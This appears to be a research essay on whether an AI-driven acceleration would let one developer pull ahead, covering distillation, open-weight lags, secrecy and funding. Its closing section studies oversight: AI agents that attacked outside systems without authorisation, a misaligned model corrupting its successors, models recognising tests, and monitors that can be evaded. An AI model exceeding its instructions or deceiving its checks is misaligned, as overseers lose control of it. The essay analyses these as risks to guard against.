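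The 5% figure is striking, but the simulation also assumes that AI has completely automated software research, which hasn't happened. Infinite growth is also very unlikely, given Ord's point about generation times. The more believable result is that a software loop slightly too weak to sustain itself could continue with a small contribution from elsewhere.

That help would come late. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until better chips and new factories arrive. The early gains could happen inside one company, but the later ones would require chip makers, so the leading developer would depend for years on firms that could also sell to its rivals. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, the later gains would also require a growing economy to pay for the research.

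## How quickly advances reach other developers

A developer whose research suddenly speeds up will pull ahead only if it makes advances faster than others can copy them. Hanson expected most advances to leak, and many still do. What leaks matters as much as how fast it leaks, because a rival that learns a new training method can use it in its next model and improve on it, while a rival that only gets a finished model can use that model without knowing how to build a better one.

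This distinction would matter less once models could do AI research well, because a rival with enough chips could use its copy of such a model to rediscover the methods. A developer that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have a strong reason to keep the model to itself.

### How advances spread

| Channel | What the rival gets |
|---|---|
| Publication | Methods |
| Staff who change employer | Methods, including knowledge of what failed |
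| Independent rediscovery | Methods |
| Released weights | Finished ability and the model's design, but usually not its training data |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Part of the finished ability |
| Theft | Finished ability if the thief takes weights, methods if the thief takes code or documents |

Leading American developers now rarely publish their advances, while Chinese developers still describe many of theirs, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the state of AI that spring. Publication therefore helps the leaders more than their rivals, since OpenAI, for example, can read DeepSeek's papers but publishes little about how it trains its own models.

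Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that seldom appears in papers, such as which promising ideas failed in large training runs. They move both to and from the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete, gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for the French company Mistral. But OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power, so the two companies can usually hire the people they want.

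Rivals can also work out a method independently, which is easier once they know that it works. A small team of academics nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having little public information about it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, in some cases with several times less training compute.

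Epoch AI doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. A rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Followers also still have to do their own research, as the large experiment budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show.

Theft is the only channel that could give another developer the full ability of an unreleased model. The model's weights are a very large file that a thief could copy, though the thief would also need enough chips to run the model. Theft is probably also the hardest channel to measure, since a developer might not notice it or might prefer not to report it.

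### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can send another company's model a huge number of questions, collect the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. People in the industry usually call this distillation. The developer needs only ordinary customer access and doesn't have to understand how the other company trained its model.

Training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers can work very well. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5% on a set of hard science questions. A smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained on R1's answers, scored 94.3% and 62.1%. A Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 83.9% on the mathematics but 33.8% on the science, so the smallest models lose a lot of the original's knowledge.

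About four billion tokens of R1's answers can be enough to distil it. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though less than tenfold, which is a larger reduction than from any other channel it considers.

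Distillation has limits besides size. A distilled model may do well on familiar benchmarks but worse on other tasks. To reason well, a model also needs a lot of its own trial and error, so a follower still has to build practice tasks and pay for that training. A model trained only on the leader's answers also has no obvious way to overtake the leader's model.

Leading developers are also making distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026, and that developers now obscure their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to a copier. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that developers who object to distillation usually complain that the copier broke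 their terms of service, because copyright law on model weights is unsettled. In July 2026, the White House threatened sanctions over distillation, less than a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an unusually strong open-weight model.

### How long the measured lags are

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a public closed model scored at least as well as an open-weight model and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had become public 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177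 days behind.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since the start of the year, up from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber abilities instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.
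- On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up on these tests. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they may be more relevant here, since AI research also requires a model to work towards a goal over many steps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor on a different set of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

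| Date | Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | 3 months |

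These numbers depend heavily on the choice of test. On the index Raschka uses, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, it only matched GPT-4, which was more than a year old. WeirdML may be the better guide to how useful a model is for AI research. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* also warns that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use, and suggests that their true lag is around eight months.

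#### Looking back and catching up

A lag of four months means that the follower has reached the level the frontier was at four months ago. Suppose a closed developer releases a model that scores 150 in January and another that scores 160 in May. An open-weight model that scores 150 in May is four months behind, but open-weight developers could take more or less than four months to reach 160.

In the May estimate, the average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of it on the same index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at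 cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The lag may also grow soon. Tom's Hardware suggested in November 2026 that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind, because the United States had made it harder for them to rent advanced chips abroad and defences against distillation were improving. This is a journalist's forecast, but a chip shortage has reportedly already led Z.ai to delay some releases.

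#### Rivals at the frontier

Other closed developers are much closer to the leader. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April 2026 scored within about five points of one another on Epoch AI's index, which is less than the uncertainty in each score. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to keep overtaking each other.

These scores don't measure everything that matters for AI research. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own coding tools, and some reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. But at least in spring 2026, several companies had AI of roughly equal general ability, which is necessary for wide distribution.

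### How much cheaper it gets to catch up

Followers benefit from falling costs. The price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold each year, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. At that rate, it falls by slightly more than half in four months. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro only $0.28. (These figures use advertised prices, which may differ from what the computing costs.)

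The compute needed for training falls more slowly. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a follower that knows the newest methods can match a four-month-old model with about 70% of the compute used to train it. If the leader's algorithms improved five times as fast, the follower would need only about a sixth. But it would have to learn the new methods, which a copy of the leader's model wouldn't include.

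Even very cheap imitation doesn't let followers catch up with the leader. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who points out that Mythos-level abilities may be very cheap next year, but that this doesn't mean "Mythos 2 will be cheaper than Mythos".

### What developers keep to themselves

In spring 2026, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, for general work, though some outsiders could use it for cybersecurity. Rivals therefore couldn't use Mythos to speed up their own AI research. They also couldn't collect its answers on a large scale to train their own models, a method called distillation that Epoch AI thinks helps followers most.

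Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would also limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Safety is enough to explain this restriction, and rivals can still use the model for other work. Models that produce research before anyone outside the company can use them are more relevant here. In October, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had written. Rivals could read the results but couldn't use the model.

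Outsiders usually measure the lag from a model's public release, which leaves out the time its developer has already been using it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally until releasing it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The public lag is four months, but the developer had the ability seven months before the follower. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. A lag measured from the release date would leave out those months and any time OpenAI had spent using o3 before the announcement.

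Developers that are behind also delay releasing their models, so an open-weight model's lag can exaggerate how far behind its developer is. Meta took 96 days to release the weights of Llama 3.1, and @IT reports that the wait between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally been getting longer. Comparing developers properly would require knowing when each first had a given ability internally, and they rarely publish those dates.

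A developer that withholds its best model loses sales of that model and might lose customers to a rival that sells a better one. It could still sell an older model that is good enough to keep most of its customers while its own researchers use the newest. The closer its rivals are in capability, the less it can hold back without losing business.

### What a lag is worth when progress speeds up

A lag measured in calendar months understates a lead when progress accelerates. Suppose a follower is four months behind and the leader's research becomes five times as fast. After one month, the leader has made five months of progress at today's pace and the follower has made one. The gap has grown from four months of progress to eight, and after four months it will be 20.

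By then, the follower has reached the level at which the leader sped up. What happens next depends on whether the follower can speed up too:

- *It stays at today's pace*, perhaps because it has too few chips. After a year, the gap is 52 months of progress. The leader had the follower's current ability more than ten months earlier.
- *It also becomes five times as fast.* The gap stops growing but stays at 20 months of progress. On a calendar, the follower is still only four months behind, so an outsider who measured only the lag would see no change.
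- *It speeds up and gets faster at copying*, so that it can reproduce an advance in two months instead of four. It then gains on the leader until the gap is ten months of progress.

If copying also became five times as fast, the lag would shrink to about 24 days, and the gap would shrink to four months of progress, the same as before the acceleration. The result would be similar if both developers sped up on the same day, for example because they used the same AI tools.

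At a steady pace, the relation is

gap in progress = leader's speed × lag

where a speed of one is today's pace. A lead therefore grows if the leader's speed rises by a larger factor than the lag shrinks, and stays constant if the two exactly cancel out. For the lead to vanish, the follower's progress, counting both its own discoveries and the ones it copies, has to be faster than the leader's for long enough to close the gap. A follower with a 20-month gap and six times today's pace would need another 20 months to catch a leader at five times.

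The same calculation applies to close rivals. If a frontier developer is one month behind the leader and starts its own fivefold acceleration a month after the leader does, it ends up five months of progress behind. That is a substantial disadvantage, but much smaller than 52 months. A close rival could therefore remain competitive, while developers that depend on open-weight models or distillation fell far behind.

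#### Whether copying can speed up enough

AI could greatly speed up some parts of copying, such as reading a rival's papers, guessing how a new method works and writing the code, but training the resulting model takes time. If training takes three of the four months and AI makes the other month's work five times as fast, the lag falls to 3.2 months. The gap would still be 16 months of progress.

The three months aren't fixed, however. More efficient methods let a follower train an equally capable model with less compute, and it could copy changes to the software around a model without any training. Training delays slow the leader too, as Ord's argument about generation times implies, but the follower also has to get hold of the method before it can start training.

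Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a three-month lag now equals nearly six months of progress at the earlier pace. In Raschka's data, major open-weight models since mid-2024 have mostly launched two to six months behind, with no clear sign that copying is getting faster.

But other developers may have started catching up faster than they did before 2024. On WeirdML, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after the first version of o1, although it didn't fully catch up. If the lag fell from 12 months to four while progress became 1.9 times as fast, the gap in capability shrank from 12 months of progress at the old pace to under eight. This is the best evidence against the fourth premise, but it comes from a period when developers released their best models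 fairly quickly, so the pattern may not hold if they stop doing so.

### Whether an intelligence explosion could stay secret

A developer could hide how it was speeding up its research, or that it was speeding up at all. Hiding the methods is much easier, and leading developers already hide the methods behind most of their advances. For example, METR's report made Anthropic's recent acceleration public, but much of the evidence for it stayed private.

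Many people would have to stay quiet for a developer to conceal a large acceleration. Frontier developers employ thousands of people, and rivals regularly hire from them. Large data centres are visible in satellite images and use a great deal of electricity. Developers also need money from investors and customers, who respond well to impressive new models. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have been eager to announce how much of their research AI does.

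These obstacles would weaken as AI took over the work. A few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't change jobs and whose every message the company can read. The company might tell other employees very little about the project. From outside, a data centre running AI researchers looks the same as one serving customers. Customers might notice that they were getting less computing power, but that could have another cause. In spring 2026, Anthropic was tightening usage limits because demand was growing faster than supply.

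Someone who spoke out might not persuade anyone. AI companies and their staff make dramatic claims so often that one more, without internal records to support it, would be easy to dismiss as hype. A company that feared government intervention, or didn't want its rivals to hurry, would also have less reason to boast than companies do now.

Complete secrecy for years seems unlikely, but a few months might be enough for one developer to gain a large lead. At five times today's pace, six months would bring two and a half years of progress. If the news came out after two months, rivals would know that the acceleration was possible, which would help them reproduce it, as similar knowledge did with reasoning models. They would still have to find the methods and train new models, and by then the leader might be using AI that none of them could buy.

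The fourth premise is therefore probably true for followers that depend on public models. It is much less certain for the leader's closest rivals, because they might need only weeks to start their own acceleration.

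## Whether more money widens the leader's advantage

The leader's closest rivals can keep up only if they can pay for similar amounts of compute. More investment makes this harder if most of the money goes to the leader, and easier if investors prefer to back its rivals.

### From ability to revenue and back

The case for the fifth premise is that a better model earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips help to make a better model. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model of AI progress. It can describe a whole economy or a single AI company, which can buy more chips and data as it grows without noticeably raising their price. The company's progress can then feed itself in three ways:

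1. Better AI finds better algorithms, which make the AI better still.
2. Better AI earns money that pays for training compute and data.
3. Better AI earns money that pays for experiments and AI researchers, which find better algorithms.

A loop has a strength of one if doubling what the company has doubles how fast it gets more. As with software and chips, progress keeps accelerating if the three strengths add up to more than one.

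On their figures, the first loop has a strength of about 0.6, because each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 9% to research and would need to add 15%. For a company that spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, the second loop would supply the missing 0.4 if doubling training compute raised revenue by about 32%. This condition seems easy to meet. According to ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*, OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. But OpenAI's algorithms were also improving and the market was new, so extra compute explains only part of the growth. Nobody has measured the second and third loops properly, and both are slow because data centres take time to build.

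The leader's rivals have loops too, so even a strong loop widens the leader's advantage only if a lead in compute brings an even larger lead in revenue. Suppose one company has 1.5 times as much compute as another, and both spend the same share of revenue on more. If the leader also earns 1.5 times as much, the ratio of their compute stays the same. If its better model earns it twice as much, it will eventually have twice the compute, and if the same relationship between compute and revenue holds, it will then earn more than three times as much. If it earns only 1.2 times as much, the rival gradually catches up.

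Customers seem to react strongly to small differences between models. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a very critical blog post about a Wall Street Journal report, reports that OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic together rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell to the mid-30s after a disappointing successor. A slight lead is very profitable, but one weak release can reverse it.

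Data could make the advantage more durable. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a company whose product generates data that improve the product. If the improvements are large enough relative to how fast old data lose value, the market tips towards monopoly. The result is theoretical, and the swings in spending suggest the market for AI models hasn't tipped yet.

#### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

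The figures in the table are unaudited. Annualised revenue extrapolates recent sales to a whole year, and Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate it differently. Investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI had estimated $70 billion for September, when OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion.

| Developer | Annualised revenue | Compute commitments | Source |
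|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $81 billion (end of October 2026) | $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 | Company filing |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion (end of November 2026) | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | Press reports |

Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, but OpenAI has apparently promised to spend more by 2030, so compute doesn't depend on revenue alone. The Anthropic figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and Anthropic's commitments include a small amount for things other than compute.

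Developers still get most of their budgets from investors, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. That cash would pay for over six years of compute at the rate Anthropic was spending in the first half of 2026. But its commitments up to 2030 average about $108 billion a year, more than its current annualised revenue.

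Revenue is becoming more important, though. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion covered only about 36% of its operating costs, based on figures in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which means revenue covered about 96% of operating costs. Investors also respond to revenue. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't grow between September and November, and the company had to cut its latest funding round by $10 billion and accept a lower valuation.

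### Who has the compute

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, calculates a score of about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, roughly what 20 equal developers would score. But it measures each developer's share by its number of models, so a minor model counts as much as GPT-5.

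Ownership of the hardware is more concentrated. Three companies have 63% of the cloud-computing market, although that market includes much besides AI. In spring 2026, Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the companies that own it can influence which developers grow.

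The concentration score for frontier models across countries rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 score covers only 23 models released by July, so it could easily change. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, even though American export controls left China short of advanced chips. A country can therefore produce many models with much less compute, but the best Chinese models were still months behind.

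### Money for the rivals

Anthropic's history is the best evidence against the fifth premise. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, when OpenAI had far more money and the best-known language model. Anthropic now reports higher revenue than OpenAI. Researchers are still leaving to start competitors, such as Mirendil and Discovery Loop, though with much smaller budgets.

Money also doesn't reliably buy a lead. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that only five companies could afford to build a leading model, and that three of them (Google, Meta and xAI) had little success doing so. This understates Google's success, since its models scored close to the leaders' on general ability. But xAI had so little use for Colossus 1, one of its two giant data centres, that it was handing it to Anthropic.

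Companies that supply compute have good reason to support several developers, because a single dominant customer could demand lower prices. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft, an early backer of OpenAI, were together expected to invest more than $15 billion in Anthropic. The chip maker AMD, which also has a deal with OpenAI, has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic may also pay its rival xAI up to $84.5 billion for computing capacity through 2029.

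These arrangements help a few large developers keep up with each other, but they may hurt smaller ones. In September, Anthropic expected to spend $518 billion on infrastructure, and it would owe about 80% of that even if it didn't use the capacity. It signed such contracts because it expects demand for compute to exceed supply. When chips are scarce, each contract leaves fewer for companies that can't make the same commitments.

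Broad ownership of AI companies is a weak reason to expect that no single company will win. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) says that a winner-take-all market is unlikely because most institutional investors will hold shares in all the big AI companies. But a fund that buys shares from another investor gives the company no money, and funds that track the market put most of their money into the most valuable companies.

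*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI will come to resemble the electricity grid, with many providers charging similar prices. It cites OpenAI's release of open-weight models in August 2025 and its later proposal that the US government run AI on its own infrastructure. Governments could support developers that private investors wouldn't, though their current programmes are small compared with private spending. But even if ordinary AI becomes as cheap and uniform as electricity, a developer could still keep its best model for its own research.

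### Whether compute keeps buying a lead

So far, the best models have mostly come from developers that used more compute. Mertens (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Company-specific methods explained 14–18% of the differences across all the models studied. This supports the view that spending more leads to more capable models, but any company with enough money can do the same.

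The leader's extra ability may also shrink as its spending grows. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compare a leading developer whose training spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. They assume that both benefit equally from better hardware, which multiplies effective compute by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms, which multiply it by 2.8. The leader's effective compute then grows 14-fold a year and the meek developer's about fourfold.

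They measure ability by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text. No model can predict text perfectly, so part of the loss is unavoidable. The rest falls as effective compute, *C*, rises:

avoidable loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining avoidable loss. The leader therefore pulls ahead at first, but eventually it has almost none left to remove, and the meek developer catches up. In the table, both developers start with an avoidable loss of 100.

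| Years | Leader | Meek developer, shared algorithms | Meek developer, private algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 29 | 53 | 86 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 59 |
| 20 | Under 0.1 | 1 | 35 |

With shared algorithms, the gap peaks at about 24 points after a little over three years. The last column shows the results if the meek developer gets better hardware but none of the leader's new algorithms, with all other assumptions unchanged. The gap then grows to about 65 points and doesn't shrink back to 24 until more than 27 years after the start.

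If algorithms are kept private, the conclusion therefore holds only in the very long run. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) accept that secrecy could greatly slow the catching up, but show that the catching up continues as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether. A long-run result offers little reassurance if an intelligence explosion takes a year or two.

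The paper also shows that the result depends on the measure of ability. On any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, the meek developer always catches up eventually. On a measure without a maximum, it catches up only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and another on 0.5%. Their accuracy is almost the same, at 99% and 99.5%. But if one mistake ruins the task, the first model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and the second has a 50% chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate again would double the length again, so the leader's advantage in task length could keep growing even as the difference in accuracy shrank.

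AI research probably resembles the second measure more than the first. The length of the projects AI could complete and the number of improvements it could find have no obvious maximum, at least until algorithms approach their physical limits. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that models learn from a fixed supply of human text, and they are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from trial and error or from AI-generated data. Their analysis supports the expectation that cheap, capable AI will be available for ordinary uses, but it gives little reason to think rivals will match a leader's automated research.

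### Three ways to change the funding

Suppose that ten equal companies each have $10 billion of hardware for AI research, and that doubling the hardware makes research about 1.5 times as fast. Investors have another $100 billion. The table shows what happens if they give it all to one company, if they divide it equally, or if the market collapses and they invest nothing. In the collapse, seven companies fail and the other three take over the failed companies' chips.

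| Case | Largest company's hardware | Its share of the total | Its research speed | Each remaining rival's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 billion | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| All to one company | $110 billion | 55% | 4.2 | 1 |
| Divided equally | $20 billion | 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Market collapse | $33 billion | 33% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

If all the money goes to one company, after a year that company has made over three years' more progress than its rivals, not counting any progress its AI contributes. The rivals could narrow the gap by copying the company or by pooling their research, since together they still have $90 billion of hardware. If they do neither, the company could gain a lead they can't close, even without an intelligence explosion.

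If the money is divided equally among ten companies, none gains on the others, but all ten are better equipped to start an intelligence explosion, and whichever starts first would still gain a lead. Dividing the money could also delay an explosion if the necessary experiments require more than each company's $20 billion of hardware.

*Market collapse.* A collapse concentrates the frontier in fewer companies without any new investment. The three survivors' research becomes twice as fast. If only one company survived, its research would be four times as fast and it would have no rivals. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that stopping the growth in investment after five years would barely reduce the leader's advantage in loss, because by then the leader would have gained most of what compute can give it.

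The survivors of a collapse might not be today's leaders. Anthropic owes most of its compute payments regardless of its sales. The Korea Times reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and that many of its large clients have no long-term contract. Google and Microsoft could pay for AI from their other businesses and already own a lot of hardware. A collapse could therefore ruin the leader and still leave fewer developers at the frontier. It would spread compute only if the owners of idle chips rented them cheaply to newcomers and those newcomers could hire the researchers who had lost their jobs.

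### When investment concentrates the frontier

Investment widens the leader's advantage when the leader can turn extra money into research that others can't copy. Scarce chips make this more likely, because rivals can't obtain the same hardware even if they find investors. Revenue that grows faster than AI capability also makes it more likely, because the leader can then keep outspending everyone without outside funding.

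More investment helps more companies reach the frontier when chip makers can supply everyone who pays, methods leak, and investors back promising challengers before they have much revenue. Anthropic benefited from all three conditions in its early years. They are less favourable for a new company now, because chips are scarcer and leading developers publish less.

The fifth premise is therefore probably true of the gap between the few largest developers and everyone else. Among those few, more money has so far kept the competition close. That could change quickly if one of them achieved a self-sustaining acceleration, because investors and suppliers would have much less reason to back the others.

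## What could go wrong, and the measures proposed against it

Faster AI progress inside one company could do a lot of harm even if the acceleration faded within a year. The company would have less time to notice that its AI was faulty, and the people in charge could gain power that nobody else could check. Investors and rivals would press the company to keep going. Governments might have to respond without knowing how fast the AI was improving.

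### Less time to find faults

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Developers usually discover this by testing a model and watching people use it, then try to correct it in the next model. Suppose a company trains a new model every 26 weeks and takes 13 weeks to find and fix a serious flaw, so the fix is ready well before the next model. If research becomes five times as fast but fixing a flaw still takes 13 weeks, a new model arrives about every five weeks, and the company finishes two more models before it fixes the flaw in the first.

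Those two models might share a flaw, because the first model helped to make them. An automated researcher can write its successor's training data and the tests the successor has to pass. Ord adds that a single misaligned AI might deliberately corrupt all the later ones.

A flaw can also pass between models by accident. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal far more often, although the lists didn't mention animals. This worked only when the two models started from the same or very similar base models, as successive models inside one company might. However, a preference for owls is much simpler than a plan to control one's successors, and nobody has reported such a plan outside artificial experiments.

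There is better evidence that AI agents exceed their instructions. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations' systems without their developers' authorisation. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that recent incidents involved models the companies hadn't released. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not have covered them.

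#### Whether people can keep up

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 changes to its code each week, and its reviewers have just enough time to check them all. AI then raises the number of changes to 8,000, while new tools let each reviewer check three times as many. The reviewers can now check 3,000 changes a week, which leaves 5,000 unchecked.

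Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. This could be partly because AI's code needs fewer comments. The researchers also cite a randomised experiment in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood it less well and, on average, didn't save a significant amount of time.

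AI could also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents leave detailed records of their work, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would never accept. Better AI may also make fewer mistakes. These points are reassuring about ordinary mistakes but less so about deception, because the company would be relying on AI to check AI, and the best models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

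#### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases before large training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing AI as well as releasing it, and says companies could also use them when deciding whether to deploy a model internally.

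For example, a company might claim that the agents in a training run won't damage anything outside it. It could support this with evidence that the agents have no internet access, and that a monitor would stop any agent that got online anyway. Suppose the agents take ten million actions, one in 100,000 of those actions is a harmful attempt, and the monitor caught 99% of such attempts in tests. The company should expect about one of the 100 attempts to get past the monitor. If it writes this estimate down, other people can debate whether one is too many.

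The 99% figure should also be debated, because the monitor may catch familiar attacks reliably and miss a new kind every time. A safety case is harder to make before training because the company has to predict what the model will be able to do. Researchers have outlined how a developer could argue that its controls make even a misaligned model safe to use, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

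#### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to what its employees have. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has promised to do the same.

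Embedded evaluators, who see the training process, could catch problems much earlier than evaluators who get a finished model for a few weeks. But a company could keep their evidence from the public, as Anthropic did when it left much of the best evidence out of the published version of METR's review. Embedded evaluators would therefore need the right to tell at least a regulator what they find, and they can't stop anything unless somebody gives them that power.

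The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would give auditors such a power:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and study it.
2. They question the people responsible, who may not use AI to answer.
3. Between them, those people must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work. They need a good grasp of the results, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since the field often can't.
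4. If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they have put this right.
5. If a unit of the company fails repeatedly, it loses its permission to release models and has to withdraw the affected releases.

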